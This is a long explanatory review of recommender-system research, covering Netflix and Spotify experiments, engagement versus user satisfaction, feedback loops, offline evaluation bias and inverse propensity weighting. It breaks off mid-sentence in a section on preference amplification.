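| Replacement for Netflix's current system | Change in engagement | Change in concentration |
|---|---:|---:|
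| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| Most popular titles | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% |

The 12% figure is the best estimate here of what personalisation adds, because it compares the current system with one that shows everyone the same popular titles. Matrix factorisation achieves two-thirds of that gain. Aridor and colleagues' Netflix study reports that about 80% of viewing hours come from recommendations. The losses are small by comparison, partly because many people who choose a recommended title would have watched something that day anyway. They can also search, and the simulation left the row of unfinished titles unchanged.

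Zielnicki and colleagues present the 4% difference as evidence against the view that newer algorithms have brought little progress. However, they used a basic form of matrix factorisation without tuning it, a practice that Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues had criticised. A tuned version might have come closer to the current system. Newer methods may also help more on data like Netflix's than on the small public datasets that most researchers use.

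### Selection, exposure and targeting

The same model can estimate why people are more likely to watch the titles that Netflix recommends to them. Suppose 1 in 1,000 subscribers would watch a certain documentary on a given day without a recommendation, and 3 in 1,000 would if Netflix recommended it to everyone. Netflix instead recommends it to a smaller group who seem likely to enjoy it. In that group, 16 in 1,000 would watch it without a recommendation, and 30 in 1,000 watch it with one.

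The difference to explain is 29 viewers per 1,000 (30 − 1). Selection accounts for 15 of these, because the group was already more interested in the documentary than the average subscriber (16 − 1). Exposure, the effect of a recommendation on an average subscriber, accounts for 2 (3 − 1). Targeting accounts for the remaining 12, because the recommendation adds 14 viewers per 1,000 in this group but only 2 among subscribers in general.

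These numbers are invented, but their proportions are close to the paper's averages of 51.3% for selection, 6.8% for exposure and 41.9% for targeting. About half of the difference would therefore exist without any recommendation. A held-out test includes this half in a system's score, because correct predictions count whether or not the recommendation had any effect. The three parts were roughly equal under matrix factorisation. Targeting mattered most for moderately popular titles, which appeal strongly to a sizeable group who may not find them on their own.

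To check the model, Netflix ran a five-week randomised experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. In each group, it recommended one category more often, such as films or titles in a particular language, in place of some titles from outside that category. When people watched less of the titles that had become less prominent, the researchers measured how much of the lost viewing went to each other title and how much went to watching nothing. They fitted the model to a control group and used it to predict these shifts. The predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the experimental results.

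This is good evidence that the model captures how people switch between titles when recommendations change moderately. But the changes were about as large as those in Netflix's routine tests, and replacing every recommendation with a random title would be a far bigger change. Zielnicki and colleagues think their estimates are probably too low, because the model leaves out the trust people would gradually lose in a worse recommender.

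### Two months of improvements at Netflix

Aridor and colleagues measured recent progress directly in an experiment with 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers between February and April 2025. For 60 days, one group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received each improvement as Netflix released it. The improvements were routine, such as adjusting the models and changing the weight given to plays, viewing time and thumbs-up ratings.

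The improving system increased viewing hours by 0.37%, plays by 0.62% and the number of days on which people watched something by 0.21%. The last figure is about a twentieth of the 4% difference between the current system and matrix factorisation, which Netflix relied on about ten years earlier. A gain of 0.21% every two months would add up to more than 12% over ten years. The 4% may be smaller because successive gains overlap or fade, or because the simulation understates how much the system has improved.

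Viewing also moved away from the most popular 5% of titles. Almost all of it went to other titles in the more popular half, and viewing of the less popular half barely changed. Concentration fell by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for plays. This fits the researchers' argument that better models fall back on popular titles less often, though even a good model still has too little evidence about the least popular ones.

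It is less clear whether people liked the titles they watched any better. The number of titles they watched for at least 30 minutes, or to the end if shorter, rose by 1.3%, and the number of positive ratings rose by 0.57%. But both fell slightly as a share of all titles played. People may have cared less about the extra titles they played, which would lower the average even if recommendations had improved. When the researchers tried to allow for this, they couldn't determine whether the newly chosen titles suited people better or worse.

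### Who measured the gains, and for whom

Netflix employed or paid everyone who wrote both studies, and five of the simulation study's six authors held a financial stake in the company. Four of the Spotify study's six authors worked for Spotify. Employees can run experiments that outsiders cannot, but they also have an interest in showing that their company's recommender works.

These studies mainly measure engagement, which can differ from satisfaction. Zielnicki and colleagues argue that engagement and varied viewing are good indicators of value to the company, because both correlate with subscribers staying. They expect better retention to reflect some benefit to users but make no precise claims about its size, since people may watch more for different reasons. Holtz and colleagues also leave open whether personalised recommendations made Spotify's users better or worse off.

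Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2025) directly studied the benefit to consumers in a large, preregistered online experiment. Ratings helped people choose well when they agreed on which products were better. When their tastes differed, ratings did not make them better off, but algorithmic recommendations did.

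## What do clicks and ratings reveal about what a person wants?

When Ana watches a crime series to the end, the film service infers that she likes crime series and recommends more of them. Economists use the term revealed preference for inferring what people want from their choices. The same inference is the main reason to think that more plays or viewing hours are good for users.

The inference depends on several assumptions. Ana must have chosen the series because it appealed to her, not just because it was at the top of the screen. The service must also interpret her action correctly, and it can misread actions such as replies, since people also reply to posts that annoy them. If she wants one episode tonight, she must also want more of the same next week. And her choice in the moment must match the one she would make on reflection.

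### Impulse and reflection

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a recommender to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing that a guest has emptied it. The guest may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away. If it had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

In their mathematical model, a user has a reflective side and an impulsive side, and sees one item after another. While the reflective side is interested, each item is worth v on average. Each item also costs W, the value of what the user could have done with the time instead. After each item, the reflective side stays interested with probability q. The impulsive side reacts only to the current item. With probability p, the item appeals to it and the user goes straight on to the next one, even if the reflective side has had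 enough. On average:

items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the time when the user's reflective side is interested, and the second covers the time when the user continues only on impulse.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8. The reflective side stays interested for five items on average and gains 1 (v minus W) from each. If p is 0, the user then leaves, so the visit lasts five items on average and is worth 5. If p is 0.8, the user sees four more items on average and loses 1 on each, so the visit lasts nine items but is worth only 1.

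| Content | p | q | v | Items per visit | Value per visit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 8/9 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Harder to stop watching, but more enjoyable | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 6 | 6 |

A company that knows only how long visits last can't tell whether its content has become more interesting or just harder to stop watching. If it keeps increasing p in the original example, visits get longer until, at p = 5/6, they last ten items and are worth nothing to the user. Above that, the reflective side expects to lose by visiting, so the user abruptly quits. But content that appeals to impulse isn't always bad for the user, as the last row of the table shows.

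Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants to benefit its users, so the problem in their model doesn't come from greed. They also treat the reflective side's judgement as what the user really wants, which some would dispute. The model shows that engagement and value can move in opposite directions, but not how often they do.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether people want the posts that an engagement-based algorithm selects. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets in the feed personalised by Twitter's algorithm and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw the tweets in random order and answered questions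 about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithmic feed. Yet participants rated its tweets only slightly higher than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations (SD), and rated its political tweets 0.18 SD lower. The SD here measures how much the answers about the chronological feed varied.

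The political tweets the algorithm chose also expressed much more anger (0.75 SD). Across all tweets, hostility towards the other political side was 0.24 SD higher, and readers felt 0.17 SD worse about that side after reading them. Readers felt more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety with the algorithmic feed. The researchers had predicted more happiness but less anger, since companies want people to come back.

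Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets, out of roughly twenty collected, that each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and more happiness than the algorithm's feed. It was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other. Following people's stated wishes therefore made the feed more pleasant and possibly more one-sided.

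This cost may be avoidable. When the researchers used hostility to break ties between tweets a person wanted equally, they greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. They also had few tweets to choose from, about half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so there may not have been many civil tweets from political opponents.

Engagement differs from stated wishes partly because different actions mean different things. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the personal values of 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter, with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values (average correlation 0.302), but the values that the algorithm promoted from among these posts correlated negatively with users'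 own (−0.150).

The posts that people liked or reposted also tended to match their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans, perhaps because people often reply in order to argue. According to code the company published in 2023, its algorithm could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. This weighting could explain the mismatch, but Epstein and colleagues haven't tested whether it does, and their data on individual behaviour include only 961 likes, reposts and replies.

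### Noise in ratings

Ratings are more deliberate than clicks, but they aren't exact measurements. Ana might give a film four stars today and three next month without changing her mind. If her ratings of a film typically fell half a star above or below her average opinion of it, two ratings of the same film would typically differ by about 0.7 stars. Even a system that predicted her average opinion exactly would have a root-mean-square error of 0.5 stars on a single rating.

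Researchers call this lower limit on error the magic barrier. If a system's measured error falls below it, further improvement is meaningless because the system is fitting random variation. Calculations in *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017) show that collecting more ratings makes the estimate of the barrier more precise but doesn't lower the barrier.

When a service averages many ratings to estimate someone's taste, random variation largely cancels out, but systematic errors remain. These can arise when people act on impulse or when the ratings a site displays influence new ones. Ratings also depend on how the question is worded. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop attended by staff from seven large platforms. Several participants had found that people answer differently when asked whether they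 like a post than when asked whether it is good for the world. On five-point scales, it was hard to get answers other than 4 and 5.

### Do "not interested" buttons work?

Many services let users say directly that they don't want something. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of feedback on TikTok's phone app with accounts run by software. Each account first showed an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting by searching for the topic and watching videos about it. The researchers then copied each account's viewing history to several new accounts. Because these new accounts started with the same history, any clear difference between their feeds was probably due to what they did next.

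In a first test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the next 200 recommendations for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested". The last figure was not significantly different from the share for accounts with no personalisation.

Kaplan and colleagues then ran the full experiment five times for each topic. "Not Interested" reduced the unwanted videos more than skipping did in 10 of the 15 runs, with no clear difference in the other five. Next, some accounts went back to watching the topic, while matching accounts continued to reject it. The topic returned in 11 of 15 runs if the account had skipped the videos, and in 5 of 15 if it had used "Not Interested".

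This return may be what Ana wants. If she loses interest in cooking and later takes it up again, the feed should go back to showing her cooking videos. But if she is trying to give up betting and watches a betting video in a weak moment, she would want her earlier instruction to outweigh that view. TikTok can't distinguish these cases using only what she watches.

The software also marked every video on the topic, which few people would do, and the button is hidden in a menu. Some TikTok users say the button doesn't work. Kaplan and colleagues point out that a control can have a measurable effect and still do less than people expect.

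On most platforms, no more than a few percent of people use such controls, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The rest aren't necessarily content. In an internal Meta document, only 0.72% of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left it on when it was on by default. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) nevertheless recommends treating choices made through controls, where available, as the most reliable evidence of long-term value to users.

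Rare signals can still be useful if a company learns from them across many users. Facebook trained a model to predict which posts people would dislike, using data such as clicks on the X that dismisses a post. Adding these predictions to its ranking produced a 3.3% increase in a survey measure of whether posts were worth people's time, and an 8–10% reduction in what Facebook called viral inflammatory content.

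### Surveys, saved items and written requests

Platforms also survey people about individual posts. These surveys can go to a random sample of users and posts, whereas most engagement data comes from a small share of users. Few people answer, so companies train models to predict how everyone else would have responded. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys like this. One said that its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with people's actual answers, so they are weak evidence of what a particular person thinks of a particular post.

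*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey question that Meta designed to predict whether people will come back. Right after a video, it asks how likely they are to return to the platform for more posts like that one. Meta collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. The answers predicted whether people returned the next day better than engagement did, or questions about whether a video matched their interests or was worth their time. The advantage was largest for people with little recorded activity. In a 14-day experiment, adding predicted answers to the ranking improved engagement, retention and measures of content quality. All eight researchers worked for Meta, and they chose the question because it predicts return visits, which benefit the company whether or not they benefit users.

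Another approach is to look for behaviour that seems more deliberate. Pinterest, a site where people save images and ideas, trained its recommender to predict which saved items users would come back to. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that this increased active users by about 0.1% in a two-month experiment with around 12 million people in each group.

Users could also describe what they want in their own words. In a speculative part of the discussion, some workshop participants thought a generative AI assistant could turn such requests into recommendations, since people's wishes are too varied for a fixed set of buttons. They also doubted that people who rarely click a button would write whole sentences.

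### What retention shows

Companies can defend using engagement on the grounds that it helps predict retention, and Zielnicki and colleagues expected retention to reflect some benefit to Netflix's users. Cunningham and colleagues found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement increases retention. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users mostly chronological feeds in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months.

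Retention can also show problems that short-term engagement does not. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some quality measures from its ranking, including one that limited clickbait. After a month, these users were more active by most metrics, but after two years they were less active. YouTube saw the reverse pattern when it recommended fewer "trashy" or tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.

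However, returning to a service shows at most that people expect to gain something from it. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user whose visits are worth 1 keeps coming back, even though different content could make them worth 5 or 9. The model also assumes that the user's reflective side decides whether to visit. If people open an app out of habit, or because their friends use it, retention is even weaker evidence.

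*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, 82% of those who switched to the algorithm used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who didn't switch. Switching raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 SD but had no significant effect on wellbeing.

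Despite this result, the algorithm may have left people better or worse off. Ranking changes typically shift broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 SD, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Only about 1,200 participants had started on the chronological feed, and the margin of error for engagement in this group was about ±0.11 SD. If the wellbeing estimate was similarly precise, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of the usual size.

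## What happens when a system learns from behaviour it has shaped?

Suppose Ana's service offers two daily news programmes, A and B. She likes them equally, and when either appears at the top of her screen, she clicks on it half the time. The service shows her each programme once, then always shows the one with the higher click rate so far, picking at random if the rates are equal.

The first two showings have four equally likely outcomes. If Ana clicks only on A, its rate is 1 out of 1 and B's is 0 out of 1. A's rate will fall towards one half as she skips some days, but her first click keeps it above zero, so the service never shows B again. If she clicks only on B, the service never shows A again. If she clicks on neither, the service keeps picking at random until she clicks on one, then never shows the other again. If she clicks on both, the service may switch between them for a while,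 but it can still end up showing only one. So in at least three cases out of four, the service permanently stops showing one of the programmes.

After another 100 days, the log might contain 51 clicks in 101 showings of A and no clicks in one showing of B. Anyone who took this as a record of Ana's tastes would conclude that she likes A and has no interest in B. More data doesn't help, because all of it is about A. Resnick and colleagues had worried about unfairly low early ratings, but here nobody has given a wrong rating. Ana may just have been busy on the day B appeared.

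### More similar behaviour without any change in taste

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated this loop for a group of users. The paper uses "algorithmic confounding" to describe the problem of a platform trying to learn people's preferences from behaviour that its own recommendations have influenced.

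They simulated 100 users whose preferences never changed. At each of 100 steps, ten new items appeared and every user chose one item, based on how attractive it looked to them and its place in the recommended list. They multiplied the attractiveness of the item in nth place by n^−0.8, so a user would pick the tenth item over the first only if it looked more than six times as attractive. They report that other ways of modelling the effect of rank led to the same results.

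Four of the recommenders used familiar methods: a popularity list, matrix factorisation, matching on item attributes, and the choices of a user's friends. For comparison, a fifth recommended items at random, and an "ideal" one knew every user's true preferences. In one version of the simulation, the researchers trained the recommenders once, halfway through. In the other, they retrained them at every step after the first ten, so the recommenders kept learning from choices they had influenced.

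Chaney and colleagues measured how similar two users' behaviour was by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number that either had chosen. If two people have each watched ten films and five are the same, the result is 5/15, or 0.33. People with similar tastes should often choose the same things, so the researchers compared the overlap under each recommender with the overlap under the ideal one.

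After a single round of training, users' behaviour became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, then returned to the ideal level. With repeated training, it became more alike under every recommender except the random one, and the effect grew with each cycle. Users did not get correspondingly more value from the items they chose, and those who got less value tended to behave more like their closest match. The simulation held everyone's preferences fixed, so none of this came from a change in taste, although an analyst who saw only the log could easily have thought that tastes were converging.

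In *T-RECS*, Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) used their own software to rebuild the simulation from its published description, and ran 400 trials for each recommender. Their numbers differed somewhat, but behaviour again became a little more alike after one round of training and much more alike with repeated training.

However, the result depends on which users the researchers compare. Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the person whose vector in the recommender was most similar. In their replication, the T-RECS team at first paired users by their true preferences instead, a difference of one line of code. Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) report in *Simulation as Experiment* that with this pairing, matrix factorisation and attribute matching made behaviour less alike than the ideal recommender did.

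This makes sense if a recommender groups people imperfectly. It will give the same items to people whose vectors happen to be close, and different items to some people who actually share tastes. Winecoff and colleagues consider both ways of matching reasonable. Chaney and colleagues also compared users at random, which avoids the problem, and again found more overlap than under the ideal recommender. The popularity list increased overlap most. The random comparison is better evidence that the loop makes a population's behaviour more alike.

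### Degenerate loops

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied a loop in which users' interests do change, because the researchers assumed that each recommendation changes them slightly. If μ₀ is the list of a user's initial interests in each item and μₜ is the list after t steps, they call the loop degenerate when the distance between the two can grow without limit:

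lim sup ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞ as t → ∞

In one simulation, the chance that a user clicks on an item is 1/(1 + e^−μ), where μ is the user's interest in it. A click changes the interest by a small amount, and a skip changes it by the same amount in the opposite direction. Suppose the amount for one item is 0.01 and Ana's interest starts at 1. She clicks 73% of the time, so her interest rises by about 0.005 per showing on average, which makes the next click more likely. If her interest started at −1, it would fall at the same rate.

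The researchers ran this model with 100 items, showing five at a time for 5,000 steps. Random recommendations changed users' interests most slowly. Two bandit algorithms, which had to learn what users liked, changed them faster, and a recommender that knew users' exact current interests changed them fastest. In this model, greater accuracy speeds up the loop. Adding a little random noise to the accurate recommender also sped up the loop, because the noise uncovered items that users' interests responded to more strongly. Larger amounts of noise slowed it down. A steady supply of new items stopped the process for the random recommender and both bandits, but not for the accurate recommender.

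The runaway interests follow from the assumed rule. Jiang and colleagues prove that many similar rules have the same effect, but they note that nobody can observe people's interests directly. Their results therefore show which designs would make things worse if people's interests reinforced themselves in this way.

### The diversity paradox

In some studies, recommendations make each person's choices more varied but the group's choices as a whole less varied. Researchers call this the diversity paradox. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, found this pattern for most recommenders in a simulation based on Amazon purchase histories, and attributed the increase in individual diversity to the feedback loop.

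A few months later, the group qualified this conclusion in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026). They started from the records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music site Last.fm, and simulated two years of further choices with eight recommenders. At each choice, a user took one of 20 recommended items with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate. Otherwise, the user chose from a mixture of popular, familiar and randomly selected unfamiliar items. They retrained the recommenders every simulated month.

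The study measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when a person's choices are spread evenly over the items they have used and rises as a few items dominate. Someone who plays two artists five times each scores 0, and someone who plays one nine times and the other once scores 0.4. A lower coefficient therefore doesn't necessarily mean someone has discovered anything new. With one recommender on the Last.fm data, listeners mostly divided their attention more evenly among artists they already played.

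At the end of the two years, users with higher adoption rates generally spread their choices more evenly, especially on Last.fm. But Amazon purchases as a whole became more concentrated. Under the recommender with the strongest effect, the Gini coefficient for all purchases was 0.71 when users ignored recommendations and 0.95 when they always followed them. When its adoption rate rose from 20% to 80%, purchases of coffee, the most popular item, rose by 36%, while purchases of electrical outlets fell by 86%. On Last.fm, concentration changed much less.

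But individual diversity fell steadily over the two years at every adoption rate. Barlacchi and colleagues therefore call the apparent increase illusory, and attribute the decline to the feedback loop.

But the choices of simulated users who never took a recommendation also became less varied, so recommendations can't be the only cause. The simulation's rule for choices made without a recommendation may be partly responsible, because it draws 40% of the options from a user's own most frequent past choices and another 40% from the items most popular with everyone. To see what recommendations add, we have to compare, at the same point in time, users who took them at different rates. Those who relied more on recommendations generally made more varied choices, even as everyone's choices narrowed.

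### How realistic are the simulations?

The users in these simulations are much simpler than real people. In Barlacchi and colleagues' model, users who take a recommendation choose among the 20 items according to the recommender's scores, regardless of their own tastes. They accept bad recommendations as often as good ones, whereas real customers would probably start ignoring a recommender that kept suggesting the wrong things. In their earlier paper, Barlacchi and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out price, brand loyalty and the desire for novelty.

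The simulated users in Chaney and colleagues' study already know, on average, 98% of what an item is worth to them, so a recommender can tell them very little. In the MovieLens field experiment, recommendations seemed to help partly by giving users information about films they were unsure of. The simulation may therefore understate how much recommendations help.

Different assumptions can reverse the result. Winecoff and colleagues discuss a simulation by Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2020) in which users avoid risk and use what they have just consumed to judge similar items. Without recommendations, these users stick to a narrow range of items. Recommendations broaden each person's choices but make different people's choices more alike. Winecoff and colleagues found that four simulations of filter bubbles differed in so many ways, including how they defined narrowing, that nobody could tell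 which assumption made their results disagree.

Field evidence is mixed too. Barlacchi and colleagues point out that their 2025 results agree with Lee and Hosanagar's experiment at an online shop. But individual listening became narrower in the Spotify experiment, and improvements to Netflix's recommender made viewing slightly less concentrated. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Nguyen and others in which MovieLens users' choices narrowed over time. Those choices might have narrowed even without the recommender. Jiang and colleagues also cite research on Facebook in which people's own choices did more than the algorithm to limit the political views they saw.

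None of the three experiments isolates the effect of the feedback loop. Companies usually compare two recommenders for a few weeks or months. If both learn from the pooled behaviour of all users, each learns from choices the other influenced. To measure the loop's effect, a company would have to train a separate model on data from each group of users and keep the groups apart through many rounds of retraining.

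### Bias in held-out tests

The loop also affects the tests researchers use to choose between recommenders. *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (2026) describes offline experiments on recorded data as the primary way to test a recommender before release. But Resnick and colleagues noticed with GroupLens that such data favour systems similar to the one people were already using. Chaney and colleagues warn that MovieLens data may favour collaborative filtering because the MovieLens site uses it.

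A few items can decide the result of an offline evaluation. In *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020) compared two forms of matrix factorisation on about 200,000 held-out MovieLens ratings, using a score that is higher when films a person liked appear near the top of the list. The first method scored higher overall, by 0.373 to 0.369, because of its large lead on four very popular films. The second scored higher on 99% of the ratings, by 0.350 to 0.339.

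This doesn't prove that the second method was better, since people may really care about those four films. Stronger evidence comes from a Yahoo dataset of song ratings, in which some users rated ten songs that Yahoo picked at random as well as songs they came across in the usual way. In another comparison of two methods, the one that did better on the ordinary held-out test did worse on the random songs. Both differences were small but statistically significant.

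Jadidinejad and colleagues then ranked 104 models with each kind of test. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, the agreement was 0.62 for the Yahoo data and only 0.20 for Coat. Coat is a small dataset in which 290 paid participants rated coats they had looked at in a simulated shop and others chosen at random.

### Inverse propensity weighting

If researchers know how likely each rating was to enter the data, they can correct for the imbalance by giving more weight to the unlikely ones. This probability is called the propensity, and the method is called inverse propensity weighting. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, applied it to recommenders, comparing a recommendation to a medical treatment that only some patients receive. Their estimate of a system's average error is:

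R = (1/N) Σ (errorᵤᵢ / Pᵤᵢ)

N is the number of possible user-item pairs, the sum covers the pairs that have a rating, and Pᵤᵢ is the propensity for user u and item i. A rating with a propensity of 0.05 appears one time in twenty and gets a weight of 20 when it does. Each pair therefore counts once on average, so the estimate is correct on average if the propensities are right.

Suppose, in a simplified version of an example from Schnabel and colleagues, that half of a service's subscribers love horror films and hate romances, and the other half feel the opposite way. Of 1,000 possible ratings, 500 would be 5 stars and 500 would be 1 star. People watch and rate half of the films they would love but only 5% of those they would hate, so the data contain about 250 high ratings and 25 low ones.

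The first system predicts 5 stars for everything, so it is exactly right about the loved films and wrong by four stars about the hated ones. The second system predicts 4 stars for loved films and 2 for hated ones, so it is always wrong by one star.

| System | True average error | Average error in the recorded ratings | Weighted estimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Predicts 5 stars for everything | 2 | 0.36 | 2 |
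| Always wrong by one star | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The recorded ratings make the first system look much better, although it can't distinguish loved films from hated ones. In its weighted estimate, the 250 high ratings contribute nothing and each of the 25 low ones contributes 4/0.05, or 80. The total is 2,000, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct error of 2.

The drawback is a less stable estimate, because it depends heavily on a few ratings. The number of low ratings will typically vary by about five. With 20 of them, the estimate for the first system would be 1.6, and with 30 it would be 2.4. Wrong propensities also cause errors. If we thought people rated 10% of the films they hated, we would estimate an error of 1 instead of 2 for the first system and 0.75 instead of 1 for the second, so the gap between the systems would look much smaller than it is.

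The same weights can be used to train a recommender. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) describes such methods as widely used. Schnabel and colleagues trained matrix factorisation with and without weights and tested it on randomly chosen items. Weighting reduced the average error from 1.15 to 0.81 stars on the Yahoo data, and from 0.92 to 0.86 on the Coat data. For Yahoo, they estimated the propensities using a small sample of the random ratings, which most services don't have. In preliminary tests with repeated training, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting made simulated users' behaviour less alike and increased the value they got from their choices.

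Weighting helped less in the study by Jadidinejad and colleagues, where it raised the agreement between the ordinary tests and the tests on random items from 0.62 to only 0.64 for Yahoo, and from 0.20 to 0.23 for Coat. Neither change was statistically significant. They had estimated propensities from each item's popularity alone and used the same value for every user. A cruder correction raised the agreement more, to 0.71 for Yahoo and 0.28 for Coat. For this, they scored the models separately on the few most exposed items and on all the others, then combined the two scores in proportion to the amount of data in each group.

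Weighting cannot help with items that a system never shows. Once Ana's service has settled on programme A, the propensity for B is zero, so there are no new observations of B to weight until the service shows B again.

### Random exploration and its cost

Suppose the service now uses epsilon-greedy exploration, picking a programme at random on 10% of days. The programme with the higher click rate then appears on 95% of days and the other on 5%. If A leads for 1,000 days, Ana sees it 950 times and clicks 475 times. She sees B 50 times and clicks 25 times. The raw log has 19 times as many clicks on A as on B, but dividing each programme's clicks by its propensity gives 475/0.95 = 500 for A and 25/0.05 = 500 for B. The service knows these propensities exactly because it chose them, so it can work out that Ana likes the two programmes equally.

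The service loses no clicks by exploring here because the programmes are equally good. If Ana clicked on B only 10% of the time, the service would get about 48 clicks per 100 days instead of 50. The loss grows with the amount of exploration and the number of bad items in the catalogue. Zielnicki and colleagues simulated entirely random recommendations and found that engagement dropped, which suggests why companies randomise only a small share of what they show. Jadidinejad and colleagues likewise think users would not put up with a service that kept showing them irrelevant items.

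A service that explores only a little learns slowly. To estimate Ana's click rate for B to within about ten percentage points, it must show her B roughly 25 times, which would take 500 days. A film service can instead apply the same rule to 500 subscribers on a single day, so that about 25 of them see B. This shows how much subscribers in general like B, which is informative about Ana only as far as she resembles them.

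## Do recommenders change what people want?

Ana still liked her two news programmes equally after her service stopped showing one of them. But people's tastes do change over months or years, and a recommender may be one of the causes.

### Three explanations for the same log

Suppose Ana's home screen shows two documentaries and eight thrillers every evening, and she watches one title. She likes both kinds equally, so she picks a documentary 20% of the time. A year later, she picks a documentary 50% of the time.

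Ana's taste may have changed for reasons unrelated to the service, such as a new job. If she is now four times as likely to pick any given documentary as any given thriller, she would pick a documentary from the same screen (2 × 4)/(2 × 4 + 8), or 50%, of the time. Watching the documentaries on her screen may instead have caused the same change by making her like them more. Only this case is an induced preference shift. Or the service may now show five titles of each kind, in which case she would pick a documentary half the time without any change in taste.

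If the service recorded what it showed her as well as what she chose, it can often tell whether her choices changed because the options did or because her taste did. It could also show her the old screen again and check whether she returns to 20%. Neither method shows whether a change in taste came from the service or from the rest of her life. Researchers can estimate the service's average effect by randomly assigning people to different recommenders.

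### Tracking drift without explaining it

Ordinary matrix factorisation gives each user one fixed vector. Koren (2009), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, let the vector change from day to day. Each number in a user's vector on day t is the sum of three parts:

pₖ(t) = pₖ + αₖ · dev(t) + pₖ,ₜ

The first part is constant, the second is a gradual drift at a speed set by αₖ, and the third is an adjustment for that day alone. The term dev(t) is the number of days between t and the average date of the user's ratings, raised to the power 0.4 and made negative if t is earlier. A gap of 1,000 days counts only about 2.5 times as much as a gap of 100 days. Koren also let each user's and each film's average rating change over time.

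On the Netflix data, this reduced the largest model's error from 0.8911 to 0.8799. A time-aware model with 10 numbers per user was more accurate than plain matrix factorisation with 200.

However, much of the change in people's ratings was from day to day rather than gradual. Koren tested a simple predictor that used only the averages for users and films. Letting the films' averages change over time reduced its error from 0.9799 to 0.9771, and adding gradual drift in the users' averages reduced it to 0.9731. Also adjusting the users' averages for individual days reduced it to 0.9605, about two-thirds of the total improvement. Koren suggests that these one-day adjustments capture moods, the influence of one rating on the next, or another member of the household using the account. None of these is a lasting change in taste. He also found that giving less weight to old ratings made predictions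 worse, partly because many old preferences persist.

The model gives αₖ the same value whether Ana's taste changed by itself or the service changed it. It can improve predictions without distinguishing the two, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to know how the service affects her. Koren describes a similar puzzle in the data as a whole. In early 2004, the average Netflix rating jumped from about 3.4 stars to more than 3.6. Netflix may have become better at matching people with films, or it may have changed its explanation of what the stars meant. Either could have raised ratings without changing what people liked.

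### Preference amplification

In the degenerate loops that Jiang and colleagues studied, a reaction to one item had no effect on similar items. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) analyses a more realistic loop, in which the recommender uses matrix factorisation and each click also changes its predictions for similar items.

The system gives an item the score s = u · x, where u is its current vector for the user and x is the item's vector. It predicts that the user will click with probability σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^−s), and shows items with probabilities proportional to e^(βs), so a larger β favours high-scoring items more strongly. The researchers assume that people's preferences shift a little further in the direction the system already predicts:

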